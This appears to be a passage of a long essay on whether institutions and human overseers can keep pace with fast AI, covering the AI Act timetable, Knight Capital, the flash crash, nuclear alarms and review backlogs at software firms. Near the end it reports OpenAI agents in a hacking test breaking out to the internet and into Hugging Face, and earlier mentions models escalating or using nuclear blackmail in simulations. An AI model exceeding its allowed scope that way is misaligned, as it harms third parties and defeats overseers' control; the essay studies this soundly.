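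Still, this is one participant's judgment of one crisis, and waiting was also dangerous because Soviet crews were preparing the missiles while the Americans talked. More time to think helped the two leaders, but slow communication had no benefit. Messages took hours to arrive, so in 1963 the two governments set up a direct line.

MacAskill and Moorhouse stress that not everything would speed up equally. People would still have to sleep, talk and learn at the usual rate, and parliaments would keep their calendars. If everything did speed up equally, only the dates would change. For this reason they offer a second version, in which the century takes its normal hundred years but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. In a world moving ten times as fast, 150 days' worth of events would happen during a 15-day notice period.

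Their reason for expecting something like this is an argument about growth rates. The world's human research effort grows by about 4% a year. The cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, and the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold, so the number of copies that developers could run grows by a factor of

10 × 2.5 = 25

a year. A 25-fold increase is growth of 2,400%, or 600 times the human rate. At present this matters little to research as a whole, because AI contributes a small share of the total. But suppose that AI systems one day contribute as much research effort as all human researchers together, and that the trend continues. A year later they contribute 25 times as much as people did at the start, and total effort has grown about 13-fold. After two years it has grown more than 300-fold.

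Progress would not rise in proportion to research effort, because the easiest discoveries come first. Suppose it takes a thousand times the effort to make research go ten times as fast. If AI research effort grew 25-fold a year, it would reach that level a little over two years after matching human effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse project that AI research effort will grow by a factor of 100 billion over a decade, even allowing for a slowdown as developers run short of electricity and chips. They think there is a roughly even chance that AI's improvements to its own software would speed up progress further.

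The argument is weakest in the step from research effort to events, because even a billion tireless researchers would have to wait for long trials. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that progress would be uneven, much faster in mathematics and computing than in drug development or particle physics. The compressed century is therefore a poor forecast for hospitals, though a better one for software. They claim that decisions would suffer, and the Cuban missile crisis is a fair example of how. They do not claim that faster progress would be worse than slow progress, and ten years of compressed medicine would save many lives.

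### The timetable of the AI Act

A real example is the European Union's main law on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), known as the AI Act. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Its duties apply in stages.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
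| February 2025 | The first eight bans take effect |
| August 2025 | Duties begin for developers of general-purpose models |
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes to postpone the high-risk duties |
| July 2026 | The postponement enters into force |
| August 2026 | The Commission may enforce the rules on general-purpose models |
| December 2026 | A ninth ban takes effect |
| December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for stand-alone systems (originally August 2026) |
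| August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI built into products (originally August 2027) |

"High-risk" systems are those that can seriously affect someone's safety or rights, such as software that sorts job applications or decides who gets a loan. Their developers will have to manage risks, keep records and show that the systems meet certain standards. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed these duties, attributes the delay to the late arrival of the technical standards and of the national authorities that should enforce them.

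Politicians took 39 months to get from a proposal to a law in force, and it will now take another 40 months before the law applies to stand-alone high-risk systems. Much of the work in those 40 months is writing detailed standards and setting up offices, which AI could perhaps speed up more easily than it could speed up a vote.

According to Leaseurope, an association of leasing companies, the Commission first wanted the high-risk duties to start when the standards were ready, and by December 2027 at the latest. Lawmakers chose a fixed date instead. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible vice-president of the Commission, told reporters that the delay was "not about backing down from the rules" (TRT World, *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*). Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the EU only bought itself time. She argues that the duties on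 high-risk systems are excessive and that the amendment left them mostly unchanged, so a faster EU would only have imposed a bad rule sooner.

The 16 months between August 2026 and December 2027 can be expressed in doublings of METR's time horizon. At a doubling time of four months there are four of them, and

2^4 = 16

With a doubling time of seven months, there are about 2.3 doublings, or roughly fivefold growth. If the trend holds, by the time the duties begin the most capable models will be able to complete tasks five to sixteen times as long as those they could complete on the original date.

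This figure does not show that the postponement makes AI five or sixteen times as dangerous, or how much harm it does. A program that unfairly rejects loan applicants may be simple and many years old, whatever the time horizon of the newest models. The harm depends on how many banks use such programs, how often the programs go wrong, and whether the victims have other remedies, such as discrimination laws. The duties on the largest general-purpose models, which bear more directly on what METR measures, stayed on schedule, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The doublings also do not show how many companies will follow the high-risk rules early because they know the rules are coming.

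One provision shows how a delay can entrench a technology. If a company lawfully sells even one unit of a high-risk system before the duties begin, it may keep selling that model afterwards without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Each month of postponement therefore lets more systems qualify for this exemption. But AI companies change their products often, so fast development may help the regulator here by ending exemptions sooner.

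The amendment itself passed quickly. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation (2025/0359)*, the Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025 and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, a little over eight months later. Pala (2026), in *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*, reports that lawmakers fast-tracked it because of doubts about whether companies and regulators were ready. It took effect six days before 2 August, when the high-risk obligations were originally due to apply. The same institutions needed 39 months for the original Act, so they can apparently move several times as fast when the change is narrow and everyone knows what will happen if they do nothing, although it is less encouraging that this change was a postponement.

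### General rules and the uses of delay

A law can cover new AI models without being amended. The duty to take reasonable care is much older than the car, and courts applied it to drivers without first needing to understand how engines work. The AI Act takes a similar approach where it defines high-risk systems by their use. A program that scores loan applicants is high-risk whether it runs on a model from 2021 or a much more capable one from 2027.

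General rules are probably the best reply to the pacing problem, but someone must eventually say what "reasonable care" or "appropriate accuracy" means for a particular system, and companies want to know before they build it. The AI Act leaves that task to technical standards, which were late. General wording therefore moves some of the delay from parliament to a technical committee.

General rules also miss some harms. The ninth ban covers AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. The European Union cited technological and social developments since the Act's adoption as a reason for adding it. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists it with the eight bans that took effect in February 2025, but it will take effect 22 months later. Other laws already covered some of this conduct, but that may not comfort people whose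 images circulated in the meantime.

Slowness can also improve a law. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, during the negotiations, and lawmakers added such rules before they finished. If the proposal had passed within a year, they would have needed a second law almost immediately. Consultation also helps, because the people a rule affects often know about problems its drafters missed.

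But the extra time helps only if it brings in new information. The nineteen-month wait helped in this case because something important happened during it and the negotiators responded. It would have helped much less if the text had just sat in a queue, and it would have been disastrous if the first serious harm had been irreversible.

### What an emergency can speed up

In a crisis, a government can do in weeks what normally takes it years. The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. Five days later, the US Treasury asked Congress for the power to spend up to $700 billion on other banks' bad assets. The House of Representatives voted this down on 29 September, and the Dow Jones share index fell 777 points, or about 7%, the same day. On 3 October, 18 days after the bankruptcy, the House approved a revised bill and President George W. Bush signed it.

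The first Treasury draft was three pages long and gave the Treasury almost unlimited discretion. Over the next two weeks, Congress added oversight bodies, released the money in instalments and limited the pay of some executives, so there was some room for correction even at this speed. The law was also broad enough for the Treasury to change its plan without going back to Congress. On 14 October it announced that it would put up to $250 billion into banks by buying their shares.

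In this crisis, the authorities agreed and acted within days or weeks, but they took years to notice the problem and correct it. In August 2007, more than a year before Lehman failed, the French bank BNP Paribas froze three funds because of American mortgage losses, so the authorities had plenty of warning. Congress passed its main reform of financial regulation in July 2010, and regulators took until December 2013 to complete one of the reform's best-known rules, which limits banks' trading on their own account.

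Several things made the rescue fast, and an AI emergency might lack some of them. Treasury officials had drafted an outline of a plan that April. Losses appeared on trading screens by the minute, so nobody in Congress could doubt that something was happening. Money was an effective remedy, and the Treasury and the central bank already had the staff to distribute it. An AI system that slowly took over decisions in thousands of companies would not cause a comparable market crash. If one did cause sudden and visible damage, Congress might act just as fast, but it might not know which remedy to approve.

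Emergency laws also carry risks. Legislators who have a weekend to read a bill rely heavily on whoever wrote it, and a bad power may outlast the emergency that justified it. An institution that sped up by treating every new AI model as a crisis would soon make worse decisions, the same result Robert Kennedy feared from a shorter deadline.

So premise 3 is too strong as a claim about all institutions, because governments have acted within days when the danger was obvious, the tools existed and someone had prepared a plan. The premise is much more plausible for new dangers that people can't easily see or undo, and it holds for any danger when the reaction window is very short. The US Congress needed 18 days to act in 2008, and a software attack that is ready in 2.4 hours will be over long before any parliament can meet. Officials can respond to such an attack only with powers they were given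 beforehand, and only if they find out in time.

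## When events outrun human reaction time

A parliament is, unsurprisingly, slower than a software attack. Premise 3 would be more worrying if it also held for people whose job is to respond at once, such as a trader watching a screen or an officer on duty in a missile warning centre. They worked alongside fast automated systems long before language models existed, so past events offer a test.

### How delay turns into damage

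To make use of a reaction window, someone has to detect the problem, decide what to do and do it before the window closes. If harm builds up at a steady rate, then

damage before correction = rate of damage × (detection time + decision time + action time)

At 100 kilometres an hour, or 27.8 metres a second, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react, which is more typical than one second, travels

27.8 × 1.5 ≈ 42 metres

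before braking begins, and roughly another 55 metres on a dry road before the car stops.

As with Amdahl's law, shortening the smallest of the three delays achieves little. The formula also understates harm that grows as it spreads. If the total damage doubles every minute, one more minute of delay adds as much damage as all the previous minutes combined.

### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes because of faulty software. These details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order with which the US Securities and Exchange Commission settled its case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

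Knight had installed new code in its router, the program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. A technician copied the code to only seven of the router's eight servers. The eighth still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that had once switched that function on. The function originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped once it had filled a customer's order. Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the function, so when the signal came, the server kept sending orders even after the customer's order had been filled.

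While processing 212 customer orders, the router made about 4 million trades. The average rate of loss was

$460 million / 45 minutes ≈ $10 million a minute

However, the first sign of trouble came at 8:01 that morning, 89 minutes before the market opened. One of Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails that named the old function in an error message. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Staff had enough time to prevent the entire loss, so the case is weaker evidence for premise 3 than it seems from the 45 minutes alone.

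Once trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account but could not quickly tell where it came from, and their monitoring tool lagged under the volume of trades. They left the router connected to the market while they looked for the fault. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which switched on the old function on those servers too.

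The table applies the formula to Knight's average rate of loss. The first three delays are invented for comparison.

| What stops the router | Delay | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| An automatic limit | 1 second | $170,000 |
| A person with orders to disconnect first and investigate later | 1 minute | $10 million |
| A person who first finds the fault | 10 minutes | $102 million |
| What happened | 45 minutes | $460 million |

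Knight in fact had a limit. It allowed the account that was filling up to hold positions worth $2 million, but it had not connected this number to the software that sent orders. The monitoring tool did not even display the limit, so whoever was watching had to remember it. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold about $3.15 billion of others that it didn't own, or

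$6.65 billion / 2,700 seconds ≈ $2.5 million a second

At that rate, the router would have reached the $2 million limit in less than a second. A limit this low might also have occasionally interrupted normal business, but those interruptions would probably have cost less than $460 million.

Knight had a smaller warning the previous October, when one of its trading desks used test data by mistake and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight responded with changes that would prevent the same mistake on the same system. A cap on the whole firm's positions would have been more useful, because it would work even against faults nobody had predicted.

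### The flash crash

The futures market had an automatic stop of this kind on 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staff of the two US market regulators, traces the crash to one large sale at a time when traders were already nervous. A trader wanted to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion in total. These contracts are bets on an index of large American companies.

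The trader's program sold at a rate equal to 9% of the market's volume over the previous minute, whatever the price. High-speed trading firms bought some of the contracts and passed them rapidly back and forth among themselves. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. The same trader had earlier taken more than five hours to make a sale of similar size, but this one took about 20 minutes. The price of the contracts dropped by more than 5% in the last four and a half minutes of the fall.

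Then the exchange's software halted trading in the contracts for five seconds. The pause let people and firms enter, change or cancel orders, according to CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange. The contracts reopened at 1,056.75, CME Group reported, and reached 1,097 within three minutes, a rise of

(1,097 − 1,056.75) / 1,056.75 ≈ 3.8%

People can react within five seconds, but they can't work out why a market is falling in that time. The regulators' staff took nearly five months to explain the fall, and in 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader whose fake orders, they said, had also contributed. The pause didn't require a diagnosis, which is probably its greatest advantage over Knight's approach of looking for the fault first.

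It is less certain that the pause caused the recovery. CME Group has an interest in crediting its own safeguard, and buyers might have returned anyway at such low prices. But the timing fits, and a program that sells in proportion to recent trading has to slow down if trading stops.

The pause also covered only the futures. Many shares did their worst trading after the futures had begun to recover. Trading firms had set their own systems to stop when prices moved too far, so that staff could check what was happening. Each firm's caution was sensible, but together these stops left some shares with almost no buyers, and a few sold for a cent. When an exchange pauses trading for everyone, buyers have time to return before the next trade, but when a firm pauses alone, trading continues with one fewer buyer.

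The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below the shares' prices shortly before. Within weeks, the SEC announced a plan to pause trading in any stock whose price moved too far.

Badly chosen limits can make a fall worse. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused its stock markets for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed them for the day after a 7% fall. Investors who feared they wouldn't be able to sell later had a reason to sell at once. The markets closed early on two of the first four days, and the regulator then suspended the rule.

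### Minutes to judge a nuclear alarm

People warned of a nuclear attack have minutes rather than seconds to decide how to respond, but nobody can recall a missile after launch. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States. Officers spend part of that time confirming the warning and reaching the president. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that he would have had six minutes to decide.

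Reaction time is short partly because governments have chosen to make it so. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, described the incentive to "launch on warning". A government that waits may lose its land-based missiles in their silos, so it is tempted to fire them before the attack lands. But missiles on submarines at sea would survive. A government willing to retaliate with those could wait until it knew whether the attack was real, which would lengthen the reaction window from minutes to hours.

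In September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty in a bunker outside Moscow when the warning system reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more. According to Scharre, Petrov knew that the satellite system was new and that new technology often fails. He also thought that an American first strike would use far more than five missiles. He called the radar stations, which should have been able to detect missiles coming over the horizon, but they had detected nothing. He told his superiors that the system was malfunctioning, although he later put the chance of a real attack at about even.

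Petrov's case is the best-known example of a person preventing a disaster that an automated system might have caused. Scharre points out that a machine would have done whatever it was programmed to do. But Petrov could not launch anything himself, and his superiors might also have doubted the alarm. The delay helped because it gave him time to ask the radar stations and to use what he knew about new equipment and American strategy, neither of which was in the warning data.

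Scharre's interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, objected that a modern language model, unlike a 1983 program, might well reason about why anyone would attack with only five missiles. That seems right, but there is some evidence against trusting such a model with the decision. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* describes research at King's College London in which advanced models resorted to nuclear blackmail or escalation in 95% of simulated crises. Pravda.Ru is not a strong source, but ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a discussion with two former US officials, also describes AI systems as more trigger-happy than people in war games. Starting a fight in a game is a different task from judging an alarm, so these results don't show what a model would have done in Petrov's position.

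People also make terrible mistakes when they have only minutes to decide. In July 1988, the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down about seven minutes after takeoff, killing all 290 people on board. Some of the crew reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, but the ship's computers had correctly recorded that it was climbing. A person made the final decision, and better use of the computers' data might have prevented the mistake.

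Scharre accepts that AI could help by detecting launches sooner and giving leaders more time. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, also known as Dead Hand, was meant to make retaliation possible even if an attack killed the leadership, by passing the authority to launch to a lower-ranking officer. It arguably also gave leaders more time, because leaders who trust such a system have less need to fire at the first alarm.

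Automation can also appeal to governments that want to make threats. According to the Bulgarian news site Fakti, Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz gave more than 100 British members of parliament and over 1,000 members of the public a scenario in which Russia attacks Estonia and threatens NATO with nuclear weapons. Some read that people controlled the threatened strike, and others read that an automated system did. In the automated version, the public were over 13% more likely to believe that Russia would carry out the threat, and the politicians were about 9% more likely to support backing down. The effect is moderate and the scenario is hypothetical, but this effect gives governments a reason to give up the chance to reconsider that Petrov used.

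### Flash war

In Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), Scharre warned that opposing military machines could produce a "flash war", much as trading programs produced the flash crash. For example, one side's drones move closer to a border, and the other side's system treats this as preparation for an attack and jams their signals. The first side's system interprets the jamming as the start of an attack and fires. Each system follows its programmers' rules for self-defence, and neither government has decided to fight. If each system responds to the other within two seconds, 300 such steps could occur in the ten minutes it might take to brief a president.

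Ships and missiles still need time to travel, so a war of this kind would presumably be fastest in computer networks and slower at sea. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that combat might outpace human control only after several decades. Since at least the 1980s, navies have had defences that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because people can't respond fast enough when several arrive at once. Crews decide when to switch on the automatic mode, and forces have rarely used it in combat. Even so, Patriot air defences shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

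An exchange can stop every trader at the same moment, but no one can stop two opposing armies that way, and a commander who pauses alone may lose the battle. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, asked how the United States would respond if its rivals handed decisions to machines that decided faster but worse. Scharre finds a speed limit on war appealing but doesn't know how anyone would enforce it.

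Requiring a human to make the final decision may not prevent a flash war. NDU Press (2018) published a fictional account of a war between the United States and China that kills millions in under two hours. Neither side in the story uses fully autonomous weapons, and the leaders authorise the nuclear strikes themselves. Fiction can't show that this is likely, but the story describes a plausible failure in which people make the final decision without time to question the information machines have given them.

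### Promises of human control

Governments have mostly responded by promising to keep people in charge. In November 2024, China publicly agreed with the United States that people must keep control of nuclear weapons. Scharre and Michael Depp call the steps since their 2024 article "modest progress" in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (War on the Rocks, 2026). Pravda.Ru reports, without giving a voting record, that the United Nations General Assembly called for exclusive human control of nuclear command systems in December 2025 and that no nuclear-armed state supported the resolution.

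Donald Trump and Xi Jinping went further when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, at least according to the US. In Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent describes an agreement that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. China's state news agency reported only that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that more than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

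Taken literally, a rule about "any military decisions" would forbid the automatic missile defences that navies have relied on for forty years. If the rule covers only "major" actions, someone has to define "major", and in a flash war a series of minor actions leads to a major one.

The Arms Control Association editorial *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), by the association's director Daryl Kimball, calls the principle of a "human in the loop" necessary but insufficient, because states have not agreed on how to define or enforce it. Kimball warns that AI may leave commanders less time and give them a ready-made list of options, which they may trust over their own judgment. He wants nuclear states to give up plans for prompt retaliation. He also suggests technical talks on automated "firebreaks" to block AI actions that could lead to nuclear escalation.

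### From trading halts to AI agents

A firebreak would be much harder to design than a trading halt. An exchange records every price, and a broker can track its own positions, so the rule can be a simple numerical limit. No instrument measures how close two countries are to war. Scharre observes that an officer can follow an order such as "defend yourself, but don't start a war", even though nobody can say exactly what it requires. He isn't sure that an AI system would understand the consequences in the same way.

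Limiting a general-purpose AI agent poses a similar problem. The agent may use e-mail, bank accounts and other companies' computers in a single task, and there is no equivalent of an exchange that can stop all of this activity at once. If it sends confidential files to a stranger, nobody can cancel the transfer the way the exchanges cancelled trades. A capable agent might also find a way around a limit, which Knight's router could not do.

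Some limits would carry over easily to AI agents. A company can cap the money an agent spends or the number of messages it sends in an hour, and the cap works at machine speed. But an agent could cancel a hospital's medicine orders by sending ten messages to its suppliers, and it would spend nothing and stay well below any reasonable message cap.

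## Whether people can oversee AI agents

A pharmacist who read those ten messages before the agent sent them would probably stop them, even though they broke no numerical limit. The main attraction of human oversight is that people can recognise harm that nobody wrote a rule against. But somebody has to look at the right messages in time and understand them, which is harder when an agent sends hundreds a day.

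### Three arrangements and three failures

A company can oversee an agent by prior approval, live supervision or later review. Under prior approval, the agent proposes each action and waits for someone to approve it. Under live supervision, the agent acts without waiting while someone watches and can stop it. Under later review, someone checks the work after the agent has finished. For example, an agent that pays invoices might wait for a clerk to confirm each payment, pay them while the clerk watches on a screen, or pay them all week and leave the clerk to check the accounts on Friday.

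Prior approval is the safest of these if the clerk is careful, but it limits the agent to the clerk's speed. Suppose the agent needs 10 seconds to prepare a payment and the clerk needs 50 to check it, so each payment takes a minute. An agent 100 times as fast would only shorten that minute to 50.1 seconds. Live supervision removes the wait, but the clerk has to notice a bad payment before the reaction window closes. Later review doesn't slow the agent at all, but it is good enough only for mistakes the company can reverse.

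Oversight can fail under any of these arrangements. The overseer may learn of a mistake only after the damage is done, or nobody may check the part of the work that goes wrong. An overseer may also see the mistake in time but take it for normal work.

Oversight can fail in different ways, and each needs its own remedy. Knight Capital's staff overlooked warnings that arrived well before the losses began, so a faster alarm would not have saved the firm. More reviewers could check more of the work, but they don't help if none of them can understand it. The speed argument is mainly that people respond too late. But fast systems can also cause the other failures, because they produce more than people can read and leave less time to study each piece.

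### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, starting in December 2027 for stand-alone ones. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

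These powers could serve any of the three arrangements, and the article mostly leaves the choice open, as long as the measures suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. It requires prior approval only when a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. In that case, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The rule has an exception for police, migration, border and asylum work where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

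Article 14 sets no limit on how many cases one overseer may handle. A bank could give a well-trained employee a stop button and 2,000 loan decisions to oversee in a four-hour shift, which leaves about seven seconds for each. The general requirement of effective oversight may forbid this, but a regulator or court would have to decide.

The article also requires developers to help overseers remain aware of automation bias, the human tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, examines how unevenly this responsibility is divided between the companies that develop AI systems and those that use them. The division matters because the developer can put a warning in the manual, but the employer decides how hurried and tired the overseers are. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy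 professionals, quotes an expert who complains that too many people see human oversight as "a panacea". The expert adds that people don't always judge AI decisions well, partly because they can't always see how a model reached its result.

### When output exceeds review capacity

Suppose a software team writes 10 changes a day and has a review capacity of 12, meaning that its members can properly check 12 changes a day. Then AI tools raise the team's output 2.09-fold, to 20.9 changes, while the reviewers work as before:

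20.9 − 12 = 8.9

The backlog grows by 8.9 unreviewed changes each working day. After 20 working days it reaches 178 changes, which would take reviewers nearly 15 days to clear if no new ones arrived. After a year of 250 working days it exceeds 2,200.

The backlog comes from throughput and would be the same if each agent took all day over a single change, as long as the team ran enough agents. Delays also begin before output reaches the limit. If changes arrive at random and reviews vary randomly in length, a standard formula for a single queue gives the average time, in working days, from submission to the end of the review:

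1 / (capacity − arrivals)

With 10 changes a day and a capacity of 12, the wait is half a day. At 11.5 changes a day, it is two days, so a 15% rise in output makes the wait four times as long. Above 12 changes a day, the queue keeps growing.

The team can keep up by reviewing less thoroughly. If 12 reviews used to take six hours, at 30 minutes each, fitting 20.9 into the same time leaves about 17 minutes for each. The team can also review 12 changes properly and release the other 8.9 (43% of the total) unread, or give some of the reviewing to AI. Hiring 74% more reviewers would work too, but few companies buy AI tools in order to hire more reviewers.

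Reviewing only some of the changes can be sensible, because some can do more harm than others. The team should read a change to the payment system before a change to the colour of a button. But the team has to judge which changes are dangerous before anyone has read them, and a change that looks harmless can break something important elsewhere.

### A company that doubled its output

The figure of 2.09 comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which studied a mid-sized firm that sells customer support software. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, by which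 time the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written.

He and his colleagues attribute only part of the increase to AI. Their main estimate, based on comparing developers with their own earlier output and with coworkers in the same month, is that AI raised output by a factor of about 1.5. But reviewers have to read all the pull requests, not just the ones due to AI. The company's total volume rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests. The pull requests also got longer, with the median rising from 35 to 61 changed lines.

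| Share of pull requests that received | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Human approval without any comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The percentages make human reviewers look less busy than they were. If the 89% is a fair figure for early 2025, the number of pull requests that a person reviewed rose by a factor of about

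3.1 × 68/89 ≈ 2.4

while the number that no person reviewed rose by a factor of

3.1 × 32/11 ≈ 9

So people reviewed far more than before, and about nine times as many changes still got past them.

Most of the extra human reviews were approvals without comment. Such approvals roughly doubled, while the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout. A reviewer can read the code carefully and still approve it without comment, so this doesn't prove that reviewers were careless.

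Before the volume of pull requests rose, the slowest tenth of those that people commented on took at least 63 hours from start to finish. This threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. Waiting times for all merged pull requests rose, then fell because a growing share skipped human review. He et al. conclude that the company kept pace by routing work around human reviewers, without reviewing faster.

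Less human review seems to have caused surprisingly few problems. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and AI-written changes were not followed by an unusual number of bug fixes. The researchers call the merge rate essentially flat, though it fell from 91% to 85%. The merge rate is weak evidence of quality, since lenient reviewers would approve more bad code. Reversals are better evidence, but they don't include faults that nobody has found yet, and a company that looks less carefully may find fewer. The results are evidence against the idea that less human review quickly ruins software, but they can't rule out a rare fault that does serious damage two years later.

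Open-source projects show a milder version of the same pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measured how often someone other than the author formally reviewed a pull request in the AI projects of 224 organisations. The rate stayed at about 80% for pull requests without traces of AI. The median gap for those with traces was 8.1 percentage points lower, but it vanished after weighting by contributor, so a few very prolific people probably account for it. "Fleet operators", who seem to be the contributors most reliant on agents, evidently skipped a lot of review even before they had agents, but their review rate still fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

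### Work that few people can judge

A team with more code than it can review can ask other programmers for help, but it is harder to find reviewers for a proof in a branch of mathematics that perhaps a dozen people understand. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes how the company ran an internal model on ten research problems, and says that "correctness is hard to establish without expert review".

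In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten more results on long-standing problems. Two months later, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released. An expert who needed a week to check each one would take about 15 working years to check them all. Experts also couldn't split the work evenly, because a specialist in number theory may not be able to check a paper on geometry.

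OpenAI reduced this problem by having a computer do part of the checking. Quartz (2026) reports that the ten August results came with a 249-page manuscript and formal proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check every logical step. The proofs contained no gaps. Many of the 722 October manuscripts also have Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that results without them could contain errors.

With a Lean proof, a mathematician no longer has to read hundreds of pages of argument. Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the paper's claim, since Lean would also accept a correct proof of a slightly different theorem. But the statement and its definitions are usually much shorter than the proof, so a person can check them in much less time.

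Mathematics is unusually well suited to this kind of oversight, however. No program can verify that a hospital's staffing plan is wise, or that an agent has understood what its employer wants. Mathematicians can also leave a manuscript unread for a year without harming anyone, while a staffing plan already in effect could harm people before anyone reviews it.

### Trusting the machine too much

People may fail to check a machine properly even when they have time, because the machine is usually right. In 1999, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flight task with instruments that always worked. Some students also had a computer that told them when to respond to an event. When the computer missed an event, the students who relied on it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the instruments.

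Even experts make more mistakes when an AI system gives them a wrong suggestion. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists chose the right category about 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 45% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the rate fell further, from about 80% to 20%.

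The same bias could make prior approval almost useless for a reliable agent. Suppose an agent asks for permission 200 times a day and one request in 5,000 is dangerous. On average, the overseer sees one dangerous request every 25 working days, after approving thousands of harmless ones. Someone who clicks "yes" every time will be right 99.98% of the time. If the agent improves and only one request in 50,000 is dangerous, the overseer will have even less reason to read carefully.

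Airports insert images of fake weapons into the X-ray pictures that security staff watch, which helps keep the staff alert and measures how much they miss. A company could do the same with fake dangerous requests, though each one would take up some of the review capacity the company was trying to save.

The silent approvals at the software company could come from over-trust, since they doubled while AI review became routine, but lack of time could just as well be the cause. A manager trying to fix the problem would need to know which, because a lighter workload won't necessarily make an over-trusting reviewer read more carefully.

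### The attack on Hugging Face

Laboratory studies measure whether people notice mistakes that researchers have planted. Two incidents at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 show how long people took to notice what agents had actually done.

In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, and the agents went looking for the answers on the internet. The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

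| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alarm goes off at OpenAI. Staff trace it to the test and advise that stopping is not required |
| 5 July | After another alarm, staff find a serious intrusion into an internal service and take it offline |
| 7 July | The hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
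| 19 July | Another alarm goes off at 12:03 UTC, and staff begin to stop the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI traces the attack to its own agents |

The agents were not too fast for anyone to follow. Hugging Face counted 17,600 actions over four and a half days, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. On average that is

17,600 / (4.5 × 24 × 60) ≈ 2.7 actions a minute

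Someone who spent ten seconds on each action could have read them all in 49 hours, so a few people working in shifts could have kept up with this attack as it happened. But they would have had to know which agents to watch among the many OpenAI was running. Ten seconds may also be too short to see why an action is dangerous.

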